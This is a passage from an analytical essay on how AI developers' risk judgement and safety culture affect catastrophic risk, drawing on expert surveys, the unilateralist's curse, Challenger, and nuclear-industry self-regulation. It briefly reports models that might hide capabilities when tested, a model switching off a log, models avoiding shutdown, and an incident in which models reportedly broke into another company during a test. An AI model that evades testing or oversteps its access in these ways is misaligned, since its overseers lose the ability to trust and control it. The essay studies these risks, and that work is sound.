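On the second premise, *Who shapes global risk* observes that the power to influence global catastrophes usually lies with very few groups. The 272 experts who took part in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. But experts can hold a developer responsible for harm it could not have prevented alone. The premise would be false if dozens of organisations could build equally dangerous systems, or if catastrophes arose from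 many systems interacting. Critch and Russell give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from various companies together wiped over a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes.

The third premise needs behaviour to matter, and the same expert study gives some reason to think it does. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. When they imagined companies and governments taking cost-effective precautions, only five risks stayed above 10 per cent, though all 24 stayed above 5 per cent. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or a loss of over 100 billion dollars, a far lower threshold than Bostrom's. It also assumed that the precautions would be taken, and getting companies to take them is the difficult part. The third premise would be false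 if training and warnings changed what developers said about risk without changing what they deployed or when.

The fourth premise would be false if competition led careful developers to abandon their precautions whenever a rival pulled ahead, or if they kept their precautions and lost the lead to someone worse. The fifth could fail if a new chief executive undid the change within a year, or if many more organisations learned to build dangerous systems before anyone had found lasting protection.

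### Five developers over ten years

Suppose that five developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of a catastrophic careless deployment. The chance of ten years without one is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 per cent, so the chance of catastrophe is 64 per cent. If every developer halves its yearly chance, the total falls to 39 per cent. Halving carelessness therefore removes more than a third of the risk, whereas Bostrom expected halving the number of malicious actors to remove 5 or 10 per cent.

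The result is much less encouraging when one developer refuses to improve. In the next example all five start with a 10 per cent yearly chance, and they cut it to 0.5 per cent one after another:

| Developers who have improved | Chance of catastrophe over ten years |
|---|---|
| none | 99.5% |
| one | 99% |
| two | 96% |
| three | 90% |
| four | 71% |
| all five | 22% |

If four of five developers cut their own risk by 95 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is still 71 per cent. Even if those four shut down, the fifth alone would have a 65 per cent chance of causing one. Once the four have improved, further effort is best directed at the fifth, the least careful developer, who may also be the least willing to listen. The earlier improvements still matter, because improving the fifth developer could not bring the total down to 22 per cent without them.

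These figures are correct only if the developers' mistakes are unrelated. If all five relied on the same flawed safety test, they might all fail together. In the extreme case, five developers that each had a 2 per cent yearly chance of failing would pose the same risk as one developer, 18 per cent over ten years. Correcting that test would then make all five safer.

Greater care also gives people more time. In the first example, the chance of catastrophe passes 50 per cent after about seven years, and halving each developer's yearly chance delays that to about fourteen. But if nothing else changes, the total risk after twenty years is roughly what it would have been after ten without the extra care. The delay is most useful if people use it to find better ways of aligning AI, or to agree on rules that bind the fifth developer too.

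## How developers judge risk, and whether better judgement makes them careful

A developer that underestimates a danger might stop once it has an accurate estimate. Improving risk epistemics, meaning how people form, test and correct their beliefs about risk, is therefore a natural remedy to consider, and it doesn't require anyone to acquire new values. But developers' estimates may be hard to improve, and developers with good estimates may go ahead anyway.

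### One bad release and five honest judges

Accuracy matters more when several organisations can each act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) model this problem in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose N developers could each release a system whose true value to the world is V, and each wants to release it only if V is positive. Nobody knows V, so each developer relies on an estimate, which equals V plus a random error independent of the others' errors. If F(d) is the probability that an error is no larger than d, a developer mistakes a bad release for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one developer does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

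If V = −1 and errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a developer goes wrong when its error is above 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes wrong is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58 per cent. The chance is this high even though all five mean well and none is biased, because the most optimistic one decides for everyone.

Halving the standard deviation to 0.5 puts an error of 1 two standard deviations above the mean. Each developer then goes wrong only 2.3 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one of the five does so falls to 11 per cent. That is lower than the 16 per cent risk from a single developer with the original errors, so in this example better judgement reduces the risk more than closing four of the five companies would.

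Developers who cannot reduce their errors can still allow for them. One way is to demand a margin, and release only if the estimate is above 1 instead of above zero. Another is to hold a vote and accept the result. How well each works depends on whether the developers make the same mistakes:

| Rule for releasing | Chance of the bad release, independent errors | Chance of the bad release, identical errors |
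|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own estimate | 58% | 16% |
| Each demands a margin of 1 | 11% | 2% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 16% |

As with the shared safety test, developers with identical errors act like a single developer, so a vote adds nothing. A shared bias is worse than a shared random error. If all five developers overrate the release by 1 and also make independent errors, each has an even chance of going ahead, and the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. A private profit worth 1 on the same scale would have the same effect as the bias.

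Developers would lose surprisingly little by applying the margin. A release with a true value of +1 would still happen 97 per cent of the time, since only one developer's estimate has to exceed the margin. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under their assumptions, the best margin is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people wrongly assume the curse affects all agents, when agents who know about it can simply be more cautious. This is right about the model, and it makes the curse a reason to teach developers about their situation, but they would have to apply the margin to their own favourite project.

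The same arithmetic applies to restraint. Suppose a joint pause has a true value of +1 but works only if all five developers join. With the original errors, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one wrongly judges it harmful and refuses.

History gives some reason to hesitate before discouraging people from acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that dissidents and whistleblowers have often done good against the wishes of their peers, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that record to argue against their proposal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They describe Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. This example suggests that the case for deferring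 to others is strongest where nobody could undo a mistake.

### What researchers and company leaders believe

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its newest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed 1,580 replies from December 2024. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

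Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents frontier developers, which publish less at these venues than they used to. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to join the 2023 round because he thought many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If many other sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader says people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

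Wording certainly affected the answers to other questions. The researchers' median date was 2042 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that experts have no track record on artificial general intelligence, so nobody can check how well calibrated they are. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence that its probability is 10 per cent.

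Getting the same estimate from several models does not make it more reliable. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question. He warns that their answers are not independent, because the models probably echo their training data, which includes published polls of experts. A company that asked several models to check its own estimate might mostly be consulting the same polls several times.

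Experts may disagree about AI risk partly because some are unfamiliar with the arguments. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Teaching them these ideas might make them more concerned, but the survey cannot show this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

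People at the leading companies are not obviously calmer than other researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

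Several prominent people have publicly given numerical estimates of the danger. Häggström reports the figure for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* gives the one for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. The other three figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

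| Person | Estimate | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | stated in 2023 |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | more than 10% | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | no period given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

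The figures are further apart than they look. At a constant yearly rate, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, while 70 per cent over three years is about 33 per cent a year. Williams's figure also depends on a condition that may not hold. Hubinger's is his personal estimate, and he considers the risk from today's models low (Financial Express, *‘AI could kill all humans’*). Others give no figure. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

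These people also chose to speak up, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, claims the worry is widespread. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports him as saying that AI's developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends.

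### Judging a case with something to gain

A developer may also underestimate the risk of its own system because a low estimate is profitable. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) describes an experiment that shows how easily this can happen. Pairs of students received the same evidence from a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for 100,000 dollars. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then the two tried to agree on a settlement before legal costs reduced their money.

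When students knew their role before reading the evidence, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about 18,500 dollars higher than the defendants', and 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When students learned their role only after reading, the gap was about 6,900 dollars and 6 per cent of pairs failed to settle. The difference suggests that people interpret evidence in their own favour as they read it, even when they would earn more by being accurate.

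The experiment applies only partly to AI companies. The students had no expertise and little at stake, and a real judge had already settled the question. Developers know far more about their subject, but they also have much more to gain, and they will not soon learn whether they were right. Their staff also know which company they work for before they read any test results, which is the condition that produced the larger bias. The experiment does not show how large the effect would be on an estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

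In a second version of the experiment, the researchers asked students to list the weaknesses of their own side before negotiating, and the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. A company could similarly require the team that wants a release to write down the best reasons against it. Outside evaluators could also do this, and would be less tempted to understate those reasons because they have no product to launch.

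### Two calculations about bombs

Honest and careful analysis can still be wrong. Manhattan Project physicists correctly concluded that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that a patch of very hot air would always lose more energy by radiation than fusing nitrogen nuclei could add, so any reaction would die out. Häggström points out that their report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. He takes this as a sign that the project's leaders tested the bomb in July 1945 without knowing that the test was safe. However, the report is dated 1946, so its wording is imperfect evidence of what they believed at the time of the test.

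Experts also made the Castle Bravo prediction, which failed because they had discounted one lithium isotope. In the explosion, fast neutrons split that isotope and produced tritium, which fuelled more fusion.

The ignition study tested whether the energy gained could ever exceed the energy lost, and found that the losses were greater by some margin. The Bravo prediction was a best estimate that held only if the list of reactions was complete. Someone deciding whether to trust an AI developer's analysis should therefore ask whether its conclusion would still hold if the developer had missed something. Tests of what a model can do are often more like the Bravo prediction, because nobody has a complete list of the ways a model might cause harm.

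A stated risk also leaves out the chance that the analysis is flawed. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of disaster at one in a million, but one such analysis in a hundred has a serious flaw, and the risk in those cases is 10 per cent. The total risk is then about one in a thousand, a thousand times the stated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Lowering the stated figure would hardly help, but having a second team analyse the risk with a different method might.

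### Forecasts, risk models and safety cases

Keeping score of forecasts corrects overconfidence. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90 per cent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The Forecasting Research Institute scores forecasts about AI on a large scale, asking experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions and measuring their accuracy over time, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*.

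Scoring forecasts is of little use for predictions of catastrophe. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that extinction claims need to be falsifiable, but an estimate of yearly risk can be tested only very slowly. If one forecaster says 1 per cent a year and another says 10, ten years without disaster favour the first by only 2.6 to 1. Forecasters can learn faster from smaller events, such as whether a model will get past a particular safeguard in testing. But a company could game the score by choosing easy questions, or by predicting that nobody will find a dangerous behaviour and then not looking very hard.

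A quantitative risk model breaks a disaster into steps and assigns a probability to each. This corrects vagueness, because people who disagree about the total can find the step they disagree on. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith assigned probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent to the six premises of an argument that misaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their product is about 5 per cent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

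Such models are easy to manipulate because small changes to the inputs compound. Lowering each of Carlsmith's first five numbers by ten percentage points cuts the final estimate to 2 per cent, while raising them by ten points increases it to 12. Nobody could show that any single change was unreasonable. A modeller can also leave out a path to disaster, on purpose or by accident, and nothing in the arithmetic will show that it is missing. Publishing the estimates for a range of inputs would reveal how much the result depends on them, but correcting for missing paths requires a critic who is free to add them.

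A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides this main claim into smaller claims and provides evidence for each. It might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, that safeguards would stop the model if it tried, or that the model has no tendency to try. Without a safety case, managers can treat a lack of alarming results as permission to continue. A safety case corrects this error by putting the burden of proof on the developer, where Häggström also thinks it belongs.

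The evidence for the claims is the weak point. Häggström gives three reasons to distrust tests of dangerous capabilities. No finite number of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A model that can tell it is being tested might hide what it can do. Testers also have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe. This last worry was borne out in July 2026, according to Insider.gr, when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test without the knowledge of the researchers in charge.

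In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. This improves on a check before release, because it would cover a model while its developer is still training and testing it. But it also makes the safety case harder to write, because the developer has to predict what further training will produce.

People who write safety cases usually want them to succeed, and they can choose a narrow claim, leave out unwelcome tests, or define "safe enough" after seeing the results. The lawsuit experiment suggests that even honest writers would interpret mixed evidence in favour of their case. Fixing the threshold in advance and paying a separate team to write the opposing case would remove some of the opportunities for bias, but neither would help much if the managers had already decided to launch.

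### When leaders know the risk and go ahead

Amodei's risk estimate of 10 to 25 per cent raises an objection to everything above. If the head of a company can state a risk that large and keep building, he is not continuing for lack of a more accurate estimate.

The reply is that such leaders also believe their own restraint would not lower the total risk. Suppose a developer thinks that AI has a 25 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and that its own withdrawal would reduce this to 24. Better evidence might raise its estimate of the risk to 50 per cent, but if withdrawing would still remove only one point, its decision would probably stay the same. The developer would be much more likely to change its decision if it learned that withdrawing would remove ten points.

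Coxon's account suggests that the missing belief differs between companies. According to International Business Times, he says many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understand the stakes "but they are locked in a race". If he is right, better information about the danger could change minds at OpenAI but would do little at Anthropic. He is one former employee arguing for a position, so his account needs corroboration.

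One reason to suspect the second belief is that it is convenient for anyone who wants to continue. Another is how the companies were founded. According to Häggström, distrust of DeepMind helped to produce OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI then produced Anthropic and xAI. Each group of founders judged that the world would be safer with their company in it. This follows the pattern of the unilateralist's curse, because the people who start such companies are those who think most highly of what their own company will contribute. Some of them may have been right, but each new company also added a competitor.

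The Manhattan Project shows how the second belief can persuade a careful person and how it can fail. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction was possible and decided to tell nobody. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb, and his disclosure set off the British project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. Many of his colleagues had justified their work by the same threat, but Bostrom notes that they carried on after Germany's defeat. Either the threat had never been their only reason, or they had found new reasons by then.

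People can test the second belief within months, unlike beliefs about extinction. Before delaying a release, a company could record how soon it expects a rival to launch something equally capable, and whether it expects the rival to speed up, carry on or slow down. It could then compare the forecast with what happened. Several such comparisons would show whether the company habitually underestimates what its restraint achieves. Learning more about rivals can also be dangerous, because a company that finds its lead is small may cut corners to keep it.

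The tests might also show that the belief is true. Each of five developers could be right that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, even if they would remove most of the risk by all stopping together. Correcting their estimates would then not be enough, because each developer's decision would depend on what it expected the others to do. Some leaders have begun to speak in these terms. In September 2026 Amodei called publicly for slower development, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that he was open to slowing down, according to Insider.gr.

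## Safety culture: how organisations become careful, and the record in other industries

Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats danger when nobody is checking. A chief executive who judges the risk well still depends on hundreds of other people to notice when something is wrong, and on managers to stop work when they hear about it. Safety culture is the part of a developer's disposition that belongs to the whole organisation, so whether it is good or bad, it might prevail over a leader with the opposite attitude to risk.

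The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, when a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the test was delayed many hours into the night so that the plant could keep supplying factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognise the dangerous condition the delay had caused. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term in its report on the accident later that year, and defined it fully in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991).

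On this definition, a plant has a safety culture if the characteristics and attitudes of the organisation and its staff ensure that safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Following good procedures mechanically is not enough. The group expected every operator to say it already did all this, so it listed signs an outsider could look for, such as whether staff follow a procedure even when they know a quicker way, whether rewards depend on output alone, and whether the board regularly discusses safety.

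The psychologist James Reason thought this definition described an ideal without explaining how to reach it. Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, breaks the idea into four parts:

- In a reporting culture, people are willing to report their own errors and near misses.
- In a just culture, they trust that managers will not punish honest mistakes, and they know which behaviour managers will punish.
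- In a flexible culture, control passes to the experts on the spot during an emergency, whatever their rank, and returns to the usual hierarchy afterwards.
- In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from its reports and makes major changes when it needs to.

Reason advises managers to start with what people do, because changing the shared values of adults to order is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

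### How a warning becomes a delay

If an engineer at an AI company notices that a model switched off a log during a test, four things have to happen before this observation protects anyone.

The engineer has to recognise a result that nobody asked for as an anomaly, which takes knowledge of how the model normally behaves and enough time to be curious. Partly for this reason, the IAEA's group wanted plants to have enough experienced staff to work "without undue haste or pressure".

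The engineer then has to report it, which may mean admitting a mistake or getting a colleague into trouble. Aviation has a well-developed system for encouraging such reports. If an American pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it to the space agency NASA within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots who have broken the rules in the previous five years. NASA removes the names from the reports and has no power to discipline anyone. Reason considers it important for trust that the agency collecting the reports is separate from the one that disciplines pilots. The scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and over 30,000 in 1995, an average of more than 2,500 a month.

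Next, someone who isn't responsible for production has to investigate. An engineer's own manager may have promised a launch date and so be tempted to accept the first harmless explanation. The IAEA's group therefore recommended independent internal units that report to senior management.

Finally, managers have to act on what the investigators find, even if the product is late. Plants were supposed to have a written policy that safety overrides production when the two conflict, and managers were supposed to show they meant it, for instance in how they spoke to staff about a delayed restart.

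A weakness at any of these steps can undo the others. If each step works 90 per cent of the time, about 66 per cent of anomalies lead to action. With the other steps still working 90 per cent of the time, that figure drops to 15 per cent if frightened staff report only one anomaly in five, and to zero if managers never delay a launch.

Some evidence suggests that the whole process works in aviation. At British Airways, the number of safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995, while reports classed as severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995. Because staff were filing more reports overall, it is less likely that serious reports fell because staff had become afraid to file them. However, the airline classified the reports itself, and Reason gives no comparison with an airline that did not change its system.

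He also notes that in 1995 the risk of a passenger being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although they flew similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He attributes most of the difference to safety culture. This is a plausible guess, but safer airlines also tend to be richer and to fly from better-equipped airports. According to the National Academies, his four-part account of safety culture has influenced how the FAA thinks about the subject, both in the companies it regulates and in its own work.

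### Challenger and the burden of proof

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA had known for years about damage to these seals.

The original design did not allow for such damage. When engineers first found it, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it and kept flying while they worked on improvements. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), this decision set a precedent. Engineers took later damage of the same kind as proof that the joint was behaving as predicted, and slightly worse damage extended the range of what they considered normal. The board compares this growing body of experience to "an elastic waistband". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger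 Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that engineers had applied heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant, and the fixes seemed to be working because the shuttle kept coming back.

NASA had a formal way to stop shuttle launches. In July 1985, after a seal failed on one flight and the backup behind it was damaged, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, imposed a launch constraint, which should have grounded the shuttle until someone solved the problem. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

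The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26 degrees Fahrenheit (−3 °C), far colder than any previous launch. Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what happened the evening before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, worried that cold rubber would seal too slowly, and their vice president, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53 degrees (12 °C), the lowest temperature they had experience with. A NASA official said he was appalled. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees. When Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not put a number on his concern, Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. One of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and the company recommended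 launching.

Lund later explained that he was used to NASA making him defend his view that the boosters were ready. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until days later. Nobody had good data on how the seals behaved in such cold, so neither side could prove its case, and whichever side had the burden of proof would lose the argument. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not fail even on the day of the launch.

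The sociologist Diane Vaughan used this history to develop the idea of normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, she calls the launch a disastrous mistake and rejects the view that NASA's managers were guilty of misconduct. She says in Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster* that the managers did not argue for a launch they knew was risky and were as surprised as everyone else when it failed.

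The commission put more weight on communication. It found that the most senior officials had never heard of the launch constraint or the six waivers, and thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Better reporting could have helped the senior officials, but Mulloy knew about the damage and still thought there was plenty of margin, so another report would probably not have moved him, and he needed a limit he had no power to waive.

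NASA changed its procedures after Challenger, and then lost another shuttle in much the same way. Insulating foam had been breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle for years, although the design did not allow for that either. After an unusually large piece caused some damage in October 2002, managers classified the incident as less serious than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's next flight. Columbia broke up on its return from that flight in February 2003 because foam had damaged its wing, and again seven astronauts died. The investigating board found that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the first accident. As the journalist Warwick reported, the board had no confidence that NASA could fly the shuttle safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. This is evidence against the hope that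 one frightening accident would make AI developers permanently careful.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are drifting in the same direction. It identifies four causes: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, organisational divisions that keep information from the people who need it, and outside oversight that loses its independence. For the last, it cites Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed in 2018 and again in 2019. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the FAA, and the paper compares this to AI companies that write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. It also warns that a company can complete every step of its safety process and still drift, because the reviews themselves approve each small departure, as NASA's flight reviews did. The paper acknowledges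 that its cases, which were picked from well-known disasters, cannot show how many organisations drift without having one.

### Whether better culture prevents accidents

Comparing culture and accidents across many workplaces is a fairer test of whether culture affects safety than studying individual disasters, because anyone looking back at a disaster is bound to find something wrong with the organisation. Psychologists usually measure culture by asking workers about safety climate, meaning how much priority they think their managers really give to safety.

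Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) combined 90 studies of this kind and others in *Workplace Safety*. When they averaged the answers of each work group, safety climate had a correlation of −0.39 with accidents and injuries, after correction for measurement error. (A correlation of −1 would mean that climate predicted accidents perfectly, and zero that it did not predict them at all.) For individual workers' perceptions, the correlation was only −0.14. Squaring these figures shows that climate is associated with about 15 per cent of the variation in accidents for groups and 2 per cent for individuals. Shared habits therefore seem to matter more than any one person's attitude.

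A correlation between safety climate and accidents does not show that climate prevents accidents, since an accident could also lower workers' opinion of their managers. Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek (2014) addressed this problem with a randomised field study, *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication*. They asked workers what their supervisor had talked about in their most recent conversation. Randomly chosen supervisors then had two individual feedback sessions over twelve weeks on how well they combined safety with productivity when they spoke to their teams, while the rest had none. Afterwards, safety climate, teamwork and safety audit scores had improved in the first group and had not changed in the second.

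The intervention took just two conversations per supervisor, and the result supports Reason's view that new practices can change a culture. But Zohar and Polachek took their last measurements only eight weeks after it ended, and they measured behaviour and audit results, not accidents.

Both studies are also hard to apply to AI because most of the accidents behind their figures are injuries to individual workers, such as falls and cuts. Reason distinguishes these from organisational accidents, which are rare, have many causes and can hurt people far away. An organisation that is good at preventing one kind may be bad at preventing the other. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005, and an independent panel later found that the company had mistaken that record for evidence that the plant was safe. An AI company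 could make a similar mistake if it judged its safety by how rarely its chatbot said something offensive.

### One checklist, two results

In surgery, safety practices can be tested by their effect on deaths. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points in an operation. They confirm the patient's identity and the part of the body to be operated on, check whether the patient has had antibiotics, and introduce themselves by name and role, which should make it easier for a nurse to interrupt a surgeon later.

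*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals around the world. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) studied what happened when nearly every hospital in the province adopted one. Both papers compared patients treated before and after hospitals introduced a checklist.

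| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations or patients | about 7,700 | about 216,000 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Deaths fell by almost half in the eight hospitals, but the changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario figures are consistent with the checklist having done anything from cutting the odds of death by a fifth to raising them very slightly, but they rule out a fall close to the one in the eight hospitals.

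One likely reason is how the hospitals adopted the checklist. The eight had chosen to take part, trained their teams, and had researchers on site collecting data. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported using it almost every time. A team can tick every box without pausing to do the checks, and official figures would not show this.

The original study may also have overestimated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes at the time, or from staff taking more care because someone was watching. Ontario also had less room to improve, since its patients were already less than half as likely to die. The two studies can't show how much each explanation contributes. But anyone who wants AI companies to adopt a practice because it worked in other organisations should at least ask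 what else those organisations were doing at the time.

The Ontario result is consistent with a warning from Kroll and colleagues, who draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey to caution against treating culture like an operating system that engineers can install. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's success depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a loss now to avoid a worse one later. Kroll and colleagues give the example of appointing an official critic. Group experiments suggest that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the person is only playing a part.

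This contradicts Reason less than it appears to. Reason believes that managers can build a safety culture by creating and combining its parts, but also says that it emerges gradually from practices that people keep up. The more important difference is over who can bring it about. Reason addresses managers, whereas Kroll and colleagues think that managers will not maintain a safety culture against their own interests unless someone outside makes them.

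Their best example of an internal commitment comes from large technology companies, where the engineers who keep services running agree an "error budget" with the company's leaders in advance. The budget sets how much failure is acceptable, and if a service uses it up, new features have to wait. Leaders can often overrule this, but the company's culture deliberately makes this hard. The budget is similar to the limit that Mulloy lacked. But it works partly because a website that keeps crashing loses money for its owner. The aluminium company Alcoa, which the National Academies praise for combining safety with profit between 1989 and 2000, likewise suffered when its own workers were hurt. Much of the harm from a misaligned AI would fall on people outside the company, so self-interest would give its developer less reason to prevent it.

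### The institute that nuclear operators built

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down on 28 March 1979. Barkett and colleagues recount that a relief valve had stuck open and the instruments gave contradictory readings, so the operators misunderstood what was happening. Operators had also got used to dealing with small faults without reporting them. By the end of the year, American nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another.

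Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) tells the story of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The title refers to the nuclear companies' realisation that an accident at the worst-run plant could shut down the whole industry, so each had a reason to care how the others behaved. The institute rated every plant after sending in a team that included experienced staff from other companies, who knew where to look and were hard to fool. At a closed annual meeting, the chief executives heard the ratings read out in front of their peers. The ratings also affected what the companies paid for cover from their jointly owned insurer.

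The institute's criticism carried more weight because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could close a plant. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that embarrassment among peers was not enough there until the regulator acted. The institute had criticised the plant for years without getting its owner to change much. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

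Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the 1980s. The institute probably deserves some of the credit, but the regulator also tightened its rules in those years and operators gained experience. There was no second nuclear industry without an institute to use as a comparison.

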